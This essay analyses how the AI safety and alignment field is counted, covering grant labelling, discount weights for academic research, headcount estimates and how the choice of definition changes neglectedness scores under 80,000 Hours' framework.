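| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Implied | Absent | Implied |
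| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| National Science Foundation's safe-learning programme | Safety of systems that learn | Named | Absent | Implied |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund, 2023 | New red-teaming and evaluation techniques | Absent | Absent | Named |

"Absent" means that a funder's stated aim does not mention a type of work, but the funder may still pay for it. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $882,000 to Apollo Research in 2023, although the fund's stated aim does not mention evaluations.

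### Why grant labels are hard to re-sort

Many grants pay for an organisation rather than a project. Five of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2023 total $14.2 million. Three, making up 80% of the money, were for general support: $6.9 million for Epoch AI, $4 million for the Center for AI Safety and $460,000 for FAR.AI. Only the $2.6 million grant to EleutherAI was designated for a disputed area, interpretability. The fifth paid for a training programme.

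General support is especially hard to divide when an organisation works across the disputed areas. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. When Timaeus announced its founding, it said it was working on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure forms during training, and expected to create evaluations based on this research. The money could therefore support all three disputed areas, but the grant record does not divide it among them. In the record, Good Ventures describes Timaeus's aim as understanding how training data and network design determine how models generalise, and adds that this could prove valuable for alignment.

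An organisation's name can also mislead. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $325,000 to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. The team later became a separate organisation, METR. Someone sorting by recipient could easily count this grant as alignment theory, because the Center is the first organisation on Nguyen and Barnett's narrow list.

Training programmes raise a different problem, because what a programme covers depends on people who join after the funder awards the grant. A programme might train one fellow in agent foundations and ten in evaluations, and some may leave the field afterwards. The label can also depend on which call for proposals the applicant answered. Coefficient Giving accepts training and mentorship programmes under its governance call but turns away work that fits its other AI calls better. One course could end up under governance and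 a similar one under capacity building.

Grants that last several years are harder to sort because researchers may change direction after the funder has recorded the grant's purpose. If the funder recorded the whole amount in the first year, later totals do not reflect the change.

When several funders support one project, each can label it differently. Schmidt Sciences says its contribution to the Alignment Project builds on its AI Safety Science programme, and OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million. The same grant could appear as alignment in the British institute's records, as safety science in Schmidt Sciences' and as corporate safety spending in OpenAI's.

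### Seven grants under two rules

Seven recent grants with published amounts show how much these problems matter. Five, already described, went to Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Timaeus. The other two, from Manifund's public listings, are $365,000 for Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI, and $10,000 for Inspect Evals, a collection of open-source evaluations.

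The narrow rule covers only work aimed directly at aligning superintelligent systems. The broad rule covers any technical work on preventing harm from AI, including the disputed areas.

| Recipient | $ million | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | Unclear | In |
| Redwood Research | 70 | Out | In |
| Epoch AI | 68 | Out | Unclear |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 11.5 | Out | Out |
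| Timaeus | 1.56 | Unclear | In |
| Forethought | 0.37 | Out | Out |
| Inspect Evals | 0.01 | Out | In |
| Total | 311.4 | | |

Under the narrow rule, none of the money clearly qualifies, about $150 million is excluded, and $162 million (52%) cannot be assigned. Nearly all of the unassigned money is Resolution's. Its agent foundations group belongs in the narrow count, but its deep-learning science may not, and no public breakdown shows how much each will receive. There is no evidence to support counting half the grant, which would give $80 million.

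The broad rule includes $232 million, excludes $12 million and leaves $68 million (22%) unclear. The unclear money is Epoch AI's. Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI, which is not technical safety work, but it also builds benchmarks, which the broad rule would count as evaluations.

Even some of the firmer entries depend on judgment. The narrow rule excludes Redwood Research because its best-known work is on control, which Nguyen and Barnett treat as indirect. If part of its grant pays for research they would accept, the unclear share rises.

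These seven grants are not a representative sample, and one of them, Resolution, dominates the result. At most $1.6 million of the other $151 million could count under the narrow rule, so the rule is easy to apply to most of that money.

### Whether applicants relabel their work

Researchers have a reason to describe their work in the terms a funder uses. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists data privacy and the security of AI software and hardware as within scope "if linked to AI safety and security risks". A cryptographer with an existing privacy project could apply by adding a paragraph about misaligned AI.

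UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* sought people from outside the field, including researchers who might never have considered the topic. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants "sharpen their theory of change", meaning their account of how the research would reduce risk. This help could improve a team's research questions or only how it introduced its work.

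None of this is evidence that applicants have relabelled their work. Testing for that would require comparing a team's questions and methods before and after it applied, and the calls and award announcements do not include this comparison. The paper counts do not establish relabelling either, because a team that entered Silva's safety class by switching from image classifiers to chatbots actually changed what it studied.

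Some funding calls make relabelling harder. In its interpretability call, Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's internals, and for tests on deceptive behaviour. Someone with a general interpretability project would have to run new experiments to qualify, which would make the new label at least partly accurate. The Alignment Project's wording on privacy and security makes it easier to qualify by changing only the description, although applicants still had to convince reviewers that their work was relevant.

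There is also some evidence that funders cannot easily steer applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders do not receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as developing better specifications for how models should behave. But filling many of these gaps would require someone to start a new organisation, which is much harder than rewriting a research proposal. The report is therefore weak evidence about academics who already have a project and need money for it.

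UK AISI said in February 2026 that applications for a second round would open that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. If relabelling is common, some of the mathematicians and economists the institute funded may continue the same research but stop calling it alignment. A count based on how researchers describe their work would then show the field shrinking.

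## Counting academic research at a discount

Most counts treat a researcher as either in the field or out of it. A count can instead include adjacent research, work that may help with alignment but doesn't aim to, at a fraction of its size. This fraction, called the discount weight, ranges from 0 to 1 and represents the value of a unit of adjacent research relative to a unit of dedicated research. At a weight of 0.2, five people who make vision systems robust to bad weather add as much to the total as one alignment researcher.

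A discount weight is separate from FTE, which measures the share of working time. Someone who works full time on adjacent research is 1 FTE but adds only 0.2 to the total at a weight of 0.2.

### Leech's model

Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, applied this method to universities in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He argued that the usual figures, such as the 2017 estimate of fewer than 100 people, were too low because they left out academics who did relevant work for other reasons. He compared these academics with the safety researchers associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good with money and effort. This group included MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Leech guessed that a third of the group's work took place at universities, and he excluded it from the academic total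 to avoid counting it twice.

He took his adjacent areas from a taxonomy by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, drawing only on machine learning, robotics and game theory. The areas included corrigibility (getting AI systems to accept correction) and parts of algorithmic fairness. His clearest example of overlap was transparency, which helps people build better systems, make current ones safe and align future ones. He noted that 6 of 11 then-current proposals for aligning AGI relied on it. He did not count social science or decision theory, though he thought they might matter just as much.

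The model starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, which was Leech's rough estimate in 2020. It then works out what share of their research is relevant:

Relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes directly into short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling AGI. Academia's contribution is the number of academics multiplied by the relevant share and by a weight of 0.2.

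Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.6%, or about 560 of the academics, and the discount reduces that number to 112. If SL is only 1%, the result falls to 11, because SL multiplies both halves of the formula. Leech acknowledged that if short-term work had almost no bearing on the long-term problem, academia's contribution would be close to zero.

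For the other side of the comparison, he found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew that 37 of them were full-time. A review of the 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers. With academic research weighted at 0.2, academia would match a community of 100 full-time researchers if only about half a percent of academic AI research were relevant.

Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the community's. He described his confidence as "High in a notable contribution, low in the particular estimates" and told readers not to trust the model's averages. He considered the model conservative because it left out industry and non-technical academics, and because he deliberately chose a heavy discount. The model also left out some advantages of universities, such as government funding and a better supply of senior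 people to train junior ones.

As a rough check, Leech looked for academic work that had helped with alignment and found nine examples. They included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour, and adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. The literature review listed about 50 paper-sized pieces of work from the dedicated community in 2019 alone, and he thought two of them were more significant than any of his nine.

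### Objections in the comments

Buck Shlegeris, who later ran Redwood Research, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought the discount was probably too small. He expected alignment to need focused attention, so people with other goals would contribute little to some of its core problems. He also pointed out that Leech's claim about productivity did not fit a comparison of nine academic results over two decades with two better ones from a single year.

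Shlegeris suggested estimating the weight from each side's total contribution, and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. If a weight of 0.2 made the two sides equal, his guess would imply a weight of about 0.09. Academia would still contribute about 43% as much as the community, which is the same order of magnitude, so the guess is a better argument against Leech's weight than against Leech's conclusion.

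Leech agreed that measuring value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed alignment contributions that way. He said his nine examples were only ones he had happened across. He also pointed out another disagreement, over how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. He had assumed they transfer fairly well. He accepted that it would help to separate the problems on which indirect work is much less useful, but was nervous about adding parameters to a model that already had so many.

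Another commenter distinguished general progress in a field from work on the problem itself. Better tools and theories in machine learning help everyone, including alignment researchers. But as a field grows, it branches out, and a hard problem that is not one of its main interests benefits less and less from each addition. Academia's past contribution could therefore be large even if new academic work deserves a heavier discount. The commenter made an exception in case alignment becomes a main interest of AI research.

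A third objection was that every cause has related research that helps it indirectly. One commenter thought it would be strange to cite the many academics who study animals as evidence that animal welfare is not neglected. Todd made the same point about most of the problems that 80,000 Hours considers, and said that indirect work should change their ranking only if it helps some more than others. Leech replied that the absolute amount of indirect work still matters, since people working on safety need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

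Some objections are hard to express as a weight between 0 and 1. One commenter thought that most academic AI research was either neutral or better for capabilities than for safety, in which case some of it should have a negative weight. Dedicated safety research could have a negative weight too, since a commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) believed that much of it had done harm by making AI easier to sell. Adding up weighted researchers also assumes that one kind of work can replace another. If a safe system needs both alignment and robustness, extra robustness researchers do not make up for a shortage of alignment researchers. Leech agreed that direct work was still necessary.

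He later wrote of the post and the replies, "I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems fair, since the replies give good reasons to doubt a weight of 0.2 but none to think the right weight is exactly zero.

### McAleese's estimates of academic spending

Estimates of academic spending vary just as much. In his overview of funding, McAleese estimates that academia contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety. The lower figure covers only academics associated with effective altruism, while the upper one also includes others. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per researcher, the range would pay for between 2 and 640 people.

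McAleese settled on about $1 million for academic research. He counted only safety research that funders linked to effective altruism had not already paid for, such as a government-funded PhD on the subject. He believed these funders supported most of the academic safety groups he had listed, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also left out the cost of teaching mathematics and computer science, although he thought universities contributed a lot by training people.

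These choices make sense in a funding total because they avoid counting Open Philanthropy's university grants twice. But they make $1 million a poor guide to how much safety research academics do, because the figure excludes academic research funded by those grants.

Including the National Science Foundation's safe-learning programme raised McAleese's academic total for 2023 from $1 million to $11 million. But a quarter of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, so by his own rule he should have added only about $7.5 million, not $10 million.

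### How much the weight matters

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 academics do adjacent research. The table adds them to the 600 technical FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025.

| Weight | FTEs added | New total | Adjacent research as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 700 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 1,100 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 77% |

Academia goes from a small addition to the field in the table's top row to most of the field in the bottom row. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these weights. Vojta Kovařík, commenting on Leech's post, thought that working on a relevant topic without knowing about existential risk might reduce the useful work by only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Those figures correspond to weights of 0.9 and 0.02, a wider range than the table's.

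The choice of weight affects the total much less for the disputed areas in McAleese's own list, interpretability and evaluations. Without them, the list has 382 FTEs. Counting their 222 FTEs at half weight gives 493, and at 0.2 gives 426. Any weight from 0 to 1 gives a total between 382 and 604. The academic total varies more because the adjacent group is many times larger than the dedicated one.

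The weight also depends on what counts as dedicated research. Even at a weight of 0.01, the 10,000 academics would count as 100 people, at least four times the one or two dozen in Nguyen and Barnett's narrow count. Someone who shares their view of the problem would probably choose a far lower weight, because on that view work on current systems contributes less. Discounting therefore does not avoid the dispute over what counts as alignment research.

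A single weight also hides large differences between subjects. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found clusters of papers on topics including gender bias, data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and detecting inputs unlike the training data. If 9,000 of the 10,000 academics worked in areas weighted at 0.01 and the other 1,000 in areas weighted at 0.2, together they would add 290 FTEs.

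Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* assesses areas one at a time by how much contributing to them or learning from them might reduce existential risk. Even a single area may be too broad to assess as a whole. A commenter on Leech's post who worked on AI for hospital radiology thought that over 90% of explainability research did almost nothing to reveal how models work, but considered the small remainder valuable and neglected.

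### Estimating a weight from evidence

Citations offer one way to estimate a weight. A researcher could collect a set of dedicated alignment papers and count how often they cite adjacent papers and how often they cite each other:

Weight = citations per adjacent paper ÷ citations per dedicated paper

For example, if 1,000 dedicated papers cited each other 10,000 times and cited 10,000 adjacent papers 5,000 times, the dedicated papers would average 10 citations each and the adjacent papers 0.5, so each adjacent paper would get a weight of 0.05. The same count could give a separate weight for each subject. Leech said his model would be much more useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem, and these weights would at least be a start.

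Citations would sometimes make the weight too high. Alignment researchers cite the optimiser they used and the model they tested, so a paper that mainly advanced capabilities could get a high weight. They also cite papers to disagree with them, or because a reviewer asked.

In other cases the weight would be too low, because researchers can't cite useful academic work they haven't read. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. A citation count would make the original methods look irrelevant. It would also leave out what students learn from their supervisors, and most indexes would miss citations in Alignment Forum posts.

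The larger problem is that the formula gives dedicated research a value of 1 whether or not it achieves anything. Experts could partly correct for this by rating papers without seeing the authors' names or employers. *What Is AI Safety?* argues for judging work on its merits, which supports this kind of rating and counts against any discount applied to academics as a group. But the experts would still disagree about what helps, as they did about Chris Olah's work.

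*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses productivity data to discount the work of new safety researchers. It draws on a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Its author, an undergraduate, gives new safety researchers that weight for their first two years and 0.7 for the next two, so 3.6 years of work count as 1.7. A forecaster later pointed out two errors elsewhere in the post, and the author warned that more were likely. Still, the example illustrates that dedicated researchers also differ in how much they contribute. The model leaves adjacent academics out of the field, which in effect gives them a weight of zero.

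### Academia's role in 2025 and 2026

Leech expected academic safety research to grow until it might be much larger than the dedicated community's. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* made a similar forecast and suggested that a PhD might become less worthwhile as "academic-style" safety research became less neglected. The paper counts broadly support both forecasts, since only about one in six safety papers at leading conferences in 2026 had a known tie to the safety organisations and their funders.

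Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reported in late 2025 that safety research was, by contrast, moving from universities to AI companies and nonprofits. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than a computer science department could afford. The average computer science PhD stipend was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, said that many researchers felt they had to join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees reported having little more access than academics.

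Both trends can be real, because universities can publish more safety papers while falling behind in research that needs the largest models. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia was not short of students. Krueger recalled that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

Academic research may deserve less weight in some cases and more in others. Lack of computing power makes some academic experiments less useful, but hardly affects proofs about how networks learn. Universities may also be better placed to challenge the field's assumptions. Transformer cites a 2025 paper that warned that research on scheming could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago, partly because a small, close-knit group writes most of it. A paper that stops others from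 pursuing a mistaken idea may be very valuable, even if it adds no new method.

Leech's categories also fit less well than they did in 2020, because some academics outside the community are now trying to solve alignment. In 2020 he could treat most of them as not trying to. If a student spends half a PhD studying deception in language models, that half should count at full weight, as 0.5 FTE, and the discount should apply only to any adjacent research in the other half. Using Leech's weight for the whole PhD would give 0.2 FTE.

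## What the choice of definition does to judgments of neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the usual way to turn a count of people into advice about where to work. Coefficient Giving created the first version of the framework. 80,000 Hours calls its three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, though other people often call the first two importance and tractability.

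| Factor | Question | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would solving the problem do? | Good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would more resources solve? | Share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How much does one more person add to the present effort? | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person |

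When the three factors are multiplied, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving good done per extra person. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, solving all of it would be worth 1,000 units of good, and 10% more people would solve another 1% of it. Those 100 extra people would produce 10 units, or 0.1 each. Multiplying the three factors gives the same result: 10 units per 1% solved, times 0.1% solved per 1% increase in people, times a 0.1% increase per extra person.

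*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, objects that any quantity would cancel equally well, including the number of dragons in a fantasy series. This is algebraically true, but the factors are useful only if they are easier to estimate than the final answer, which is why 80,000 Hours separates them. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation used to score tractability qualitatively but now asks what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve.

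### From the framework to k/R

Most people who cite a headcount as evidence of neglect skip the full calculation and rely on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt, in essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argued that the benefits of work in a field tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested:

V = k ln R + c

If the value of the work is V = k ln R + c, where R is the number of people doing it and k and c are constants, then one more person adds about k/R. The 1/R factor represents neglectedness, and k combines importance and tractability. Each doubling of R adds the same value, about 0.69k.

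The argument for the logarithm assumes a field has many separate problems. Some take a week to solve and others decades, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, solving those in each range takes ten times as much work as in the one before and produces the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt points to American drug approvals, which have risen roughly in a straight line while spending on research grew exponentially.

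Cotton-Barratt also says that this argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next best, and that it becomes unreliable at the very beginning and end of a field. He cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted leading contributors in various fields and found that their number grew logarithmically in mature fields, but with the square root of total contributors in new ones.

### What an extra person is worth under each count

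Let N be the number of dedicated researchers, E the number of people in the disputed areas and d their discount weight. Then:

R = N + dE

The recount of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 382 for N and 222 for E, the people listed under interpretability and evaluations. The table also includes a narrow count of 12 and two broader counts, and for now it keeps k constant. The last column uses 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, on which a problem with one full-time worker scores 12 and the score falls by two points for every tenfold increase in workers.

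| Who counts | R | Value of an extra dedicated researcher (all 604 = 1) | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and theory only | 12 | 50 | 9.8 |
| Disputed areas at weight 0 | 382 | 1.58 | 6.8 |
| Disputed areas at weight 0.5 | 493 | 1.23 | 6.6 |
| Disputed areas at weight 1 | 604 | 1 | 6.4 |
| All 604 and 500 people in post-training | 1,104 | 0.55 | 5.9 |
| All 604 and 10,000 academics at weight 0.2 | 2,604 | 0.23 | 5.2 |

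Moving the weight from 0 to 1 lowers the value of an extra dedicated researcher by 37%, which changes the total score by 0.4 points. This is a small change, since 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less as a close call. The narrow count makes an extra person look 50 times as valuable as the full count does, a difference of 3.4 points. Going from 2,604 people to 12 adds 4.7 points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their scores differ by at least four points, so a change of definition could be enough to produce that confidence.

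The weight d matters much more to someone thinking of joining a disputed area than to a theorist, for whom it has little effect on how crowded the field looks. Someone who joins the disputed area adds only d units of effort, so their work is worth dk/R. An extra interpretability researcher is worth 28% as much at a weight of 0.2 as at full weight, and nothing at a weight of 0, so the choice of weight can decide whether that researcher should take the job.

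The 50-fold figure also depends on the logarithm. If alignment still behaves like one of Wagner-Döbler's new fields, the value of an extra person falls with the square root of R, and using the narrow count raises the estimate of that value only sevenfold. Removing the disputed areas would then change the estimate by about a fifth instead of a third.

When headcount and funding give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are. Manifund's total of $566 million for 2025 gives the broad field a score of 4.5. If Resolution spent its $160 million grant evenly over four years, that money alone would lower the narrow field's score from 9.8 to 6.8. The gap between the narrow and broad definitions would then shrink from 3.4 points to 2.3.

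A commenter from 80,000 Hours under *Against neglectedness* suggested a different way to calculate effective resources, multiplying the square root of funding by the square root of talent. If returns are k times the logarithm of effective resources, an extra researcher is worth k/(2T), where T is the number of researchers, regardless of funding. An extra dollar is worth k/(2F), where F is total funding. On this model, someone choosing a career should consider the headcount and a donor should consider total funding, and Resolution's grant does not make theory more crowded for theorists until it funds new hires.

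### Why k changes with the definition

The table can be misleading because k changes when the boundary moves. Doubling the narrow field means hiring 12 people and doubling the broad one means hiring 604, so keeping k fixed assumes that 12 more theorists would reduce the risk as much as 604 more people spread across theory, oversight, interpretability, evaluations and the other areas on the list. If doubling the narrow field would achieve only a fiftieth as much as doubling the broad one, the narrow field's 50-fold advantage disappears.

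There is one view on which k really is the same, which is that the other 592 people contribute nothing to aligning superintelligence. But even a small contribution from them changes the result considerably:

| Weight given to the other 592 people | R | Value of an extra narrow researcher (all 604 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 130 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 604 | 1 |

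Someone who believes that 20 people doing control, interpretability and similar work achieve as much as one theorist should therefore use 15, not 50.

80,000 Hours warns that people must assess importance and neglectedness for the same problem, or the result will be wrong. The same applies to tractability, since it measures the share of that problem that a given increase in effort would solve. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. That finding is valid, but comparing malaria with the whole of education would be misleading, and someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by changing its definition.

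80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning the work of people who are consciously trying to solve the problem. In its example, few institutes study how to prevent ageing, but most progress probably comes indirectly, from the far larger field of biomedical research. 80,000 Hours leaves that field out of the count and lowers the tractability score instead, because doubling the direct effort will achieve less where other people have already tried many of the promising approaches. It says that a weighted count of direct and indirect effort should give roughly the same answer if the same count is used for both neglectedness and tractability.

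If each of the 12 theorists counts as 1 and each of the other 592 people as 0.05, total effort is about 42, and an extra theorist is worth k/42. Counting only the theorists gives the same value if k is adjusted to match. Another 12 theorists would double the narrow count but raise total effort by only 29%, so the correct constant for that count is 0.29k, and 0.29k divided by 12 is again k/42. Using k/12 instead is a mistake because it takes R from the narrow count and k from the broad one.

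### Testing the claim that almost nobody works on alignment

Nguyen and Barnett's claim in *PSA* is only about R, and they draw no conclusion about the value of joining. To draw one, a reader would have to supply the other two factors.

Importance is easy to compare across definitions, because the narrow and broad fields largely share an aim. If that aim is a future in which superintelligent AI is aligned, it is equally valuable whichever group one counts. The disagreement is over tractability, or how much closer another dozen people doing direct work would bring that future.

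People who dismiss work on current models tend to think alignment is very hard, which lowers their estimates of both k and R in k/R. They estimate a smaller R because they count fewer people as doing anything useful, and a smaller k because they think a dozen more theorists would probably not solve the problem either. They can consistently believe that almost nobody works on alignment and that it is a poor choice for the next recruit.

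The commenter who counted a few hundred people in direct alignment work took nearly the opposite position. An extra person looks perhaps 25 times less valuable with that count than with a count of 12, but the commenter still considered foundational work underrated. Someone who rejects the narrow count can therefore still recommend the narrow work because they think it is better than average.

*Against neglectedness* raises the deeper objection that some problems yield almost no benefit until somebody finishes the last piece. It gives safe AI as a possible example, if any small error could still lead to disaster. Early and late work are then equally necessary, so diminishing returns are largely irrelevant and a small R is no reason to join. But this assumes a fixed amount of work, and nobody knows how much alignment requires. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a single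 problem of unknown difficulty also often grow with the logarithm of resources, because each doubling of effort has a similar chance of solving it. The objection is a good reason to doubt claims about what the field has achieved so far, but a weaker reason to ignore the field's size.

### The ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers

Another common argument that alignment is neglected compares the number of alignment researchers with the number of people making AI more capable. In 2023, the figures cited were 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of about 1 to 300. The ratio is still in use. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* gives at most one AI safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers.

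Both numbers in the 2023 comparison cover broader groups than their labels suggest. The 300 matches McAleese's 2022 count of everyone in technical AI safety. The 100,000 was a guess at the size of the whole machine-learning field, based partly on one 2021 conference's attendance of 30,000.

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo objects to the figure of 100,000 because most machine-learning research is applications research on narrow products. Someone who trains a camera to spot faulty bottles is neither aligning a superintelligence nor bringing one closer, so they shouldn't be counted on either side of the ratio.

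Ngo gives no figure for the share of the 100,000 researchers who work on applications. The table shows the number of capabilities researchers per alignment researcher if that share is zero, three quarters or nine tenths.

| Who counts as an alignment researcher | 100,000 in capabilities | 25,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrow 12 | 8,333 | 2,083 | 833 |
| The 300 in the 2023 comparison | 333 | 83 | 33 |
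| 382, without the disputed areas | 262 | 65 | 26 |
| All 604 | 166 | 41 | 17 |
| 1,104, with post-training | 91 | 23 | 9 |

The ratios range from 9 to more than 8,000. None of them describes the field in 2026, because the headcounts come from different years and the 100,000 figure is probably out of date. Both numbers in each ratio also depend on how one defines the fields, so people who want a dramatic ratio can combine a narrow definition of alignment with a broad definition of capabilities.

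The contrast is less dramatic when the definitions on both sides are equally broad. According to the summary that repeats the ratio of 1 to 300, AI safety "in a broad sense" made up 3.3% of AI publications in 2023, or about one in 30. That is ten times its share of people. Some of the difference must come from academics outside the safety organisations, and some from the wider definition. According to the same summary, some researchers are confident that most of this work does not produce robust solutions to alignment, so judgments of neglectedness again depend on how much weight one gives this work.

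Even a well-constructed ratio does not measure neglectedness in the framework's sense, because k/R does not include capabilities researchers. If 10,000 engineers left advertising to train frontier models tomorrow, the ratio would get much worse, but just as many of the easiest alignment problems would still be available to work on. The move could shorten the time available, which affects how much of the problem alignment researchers can expect to solve. The ratio is better evidence of whether alignment work is keeping pace with capabilities work, and for that purpose Ngo's smaller denominator is the right one because it excludes people doing unrelated work, such as inspecting bottles.

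### A crowded field with empty agendas

A field can have many people even if nobody works on some of its agendas. *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (Dickens, 2025) reports on a three-month search for neglected projects, a search commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The report covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, but Dickens concentrated on advocacy about existential risk from AI and on making advanced AI go well for animals.

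Dickens left out technical safety research mainly because he thought it was much better funded than policy. His definition of technical research is broad and includes alignment, control, interpretability and monitoring. As a rough check, he had ChatGPT's research tool compare the two fields, and it found about twice as many people and twice the budget in technical research as in policy. Dickens noted that the tool made some counting errors and missed independent alignment researchers. He believed the real imbalance between technical research and advocacy was larger, because most of what the tool called policy was either research or unrelated to existential risk. He also cited an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

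McAleese's lists have 604 technical people and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy, a much smaller gap than two to one. Excluding interpretability and evaluations reduces the technical side to 382, making it the smaller group. This does not refute Dickens, whose concern is advocacy. If Green-Lowe's ratio applied to the 489, about 120 of them would be advocates, still far fewer than 382. Advocacy would look crowded only when compared with something like the narrow count of 12.

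Dickens accepts that some technical subfields may be underfunded, but says that he is poorly placed to find them and that many grantmakers are already looking. He still came across several gaps. To his knowledge, every major alignment plan relies on "bootstrapping", or using AI to solve alignment. He thinks even someone 90% confident in bootstrapping should want a backup, but he knew of no meaningful technical plan that avoided it. The closest was a research agenda by John Wentworth, which he thought was missing a huge central piece. He also knew of nobody writing a rigorous analysis of how bootstrapping could fail.

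By the shortcut, both projects should be extraordinarily valuable, since R is near zero and k/R has no upper limit as R approaches zero. Dickens recommends neither as a priority, for reasons that in the framework's terms imply a small k. He thinks a satisfactory plan without bootstrapping is highly unlikely to exist, and that searching for one is not a good use of additional philanthropic money. The critical analysis would be feasible to write, but he doubts that it would change companies' plans.

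*Against neglectedness* points out that the formula is undefined when nobody works on a problem. This matters more for agendas than for fields, because anyone can divide a field into agendas so narrow that nobody works on some of them. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise, since even obscure problems usually attract somebody. The same caution applies to Dickens's gaps, which are based on what one person had heard of after three months.

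Dickens does use the shortcut once, in what he calls an extremely basic case for work on AI and animal welfare. He supposes an 80% chance that AI aligned with humans will also be good for animals, leaving a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on that outcome receives much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety, and the report's executive summary puts it at under 5% of AI safety resources. If cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested," the next dollar is better spent on the animal work. With a fifth of the importance and a twentieth of the resources, that dollar would do four times as much good as it would in AI safety, if both problems are equally tractable.

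This argument compares a narrow cause with a broad one. Suppose the 5% applied to people as well as money, so that about 30 people worked on AI and animals. That is a twentieth of the broad count of 604, but two and a half times the narrow count of 12. If we use the narrow count instead, the same reasoning implies that alignment is about 12 times as good a choice as animal welfare. Neither result is reliable, because k has to change with the count, but they show how easily redrawing the boundary of AI safety can reverse its ranking against another cause.

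People can also disagree about whether an agenda is neglected because they disagree about which work serves it. In the discussion under *Is AI safety still neglected?*, one commenter said that the neglected part was research on preventing s-risks, futures with suffering on an enormous scale. Another replied that researchers who cared only about s-risks would produce much the same technical work as today. A third disagreed, citing conflict between powerful AI systems, which the Center on Long-Term Risk studies and most of the field does not. Their counts of s-risk researchers could range from a handful to several hundred, depending on how much weight they gave to ordinary alignment work.

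### When to use a narrow or a broad count

Funders can miss the gaps that matter most to them when a field's total is large. If 600 more people joined evaluation teams, McAleese's technical total would double, even with nobody new in agent foundations. Funders who looked only at the total might conclude that the field had enough people. With a narrow count, they could see what was missing and then ask whether anyone could make progress on it.

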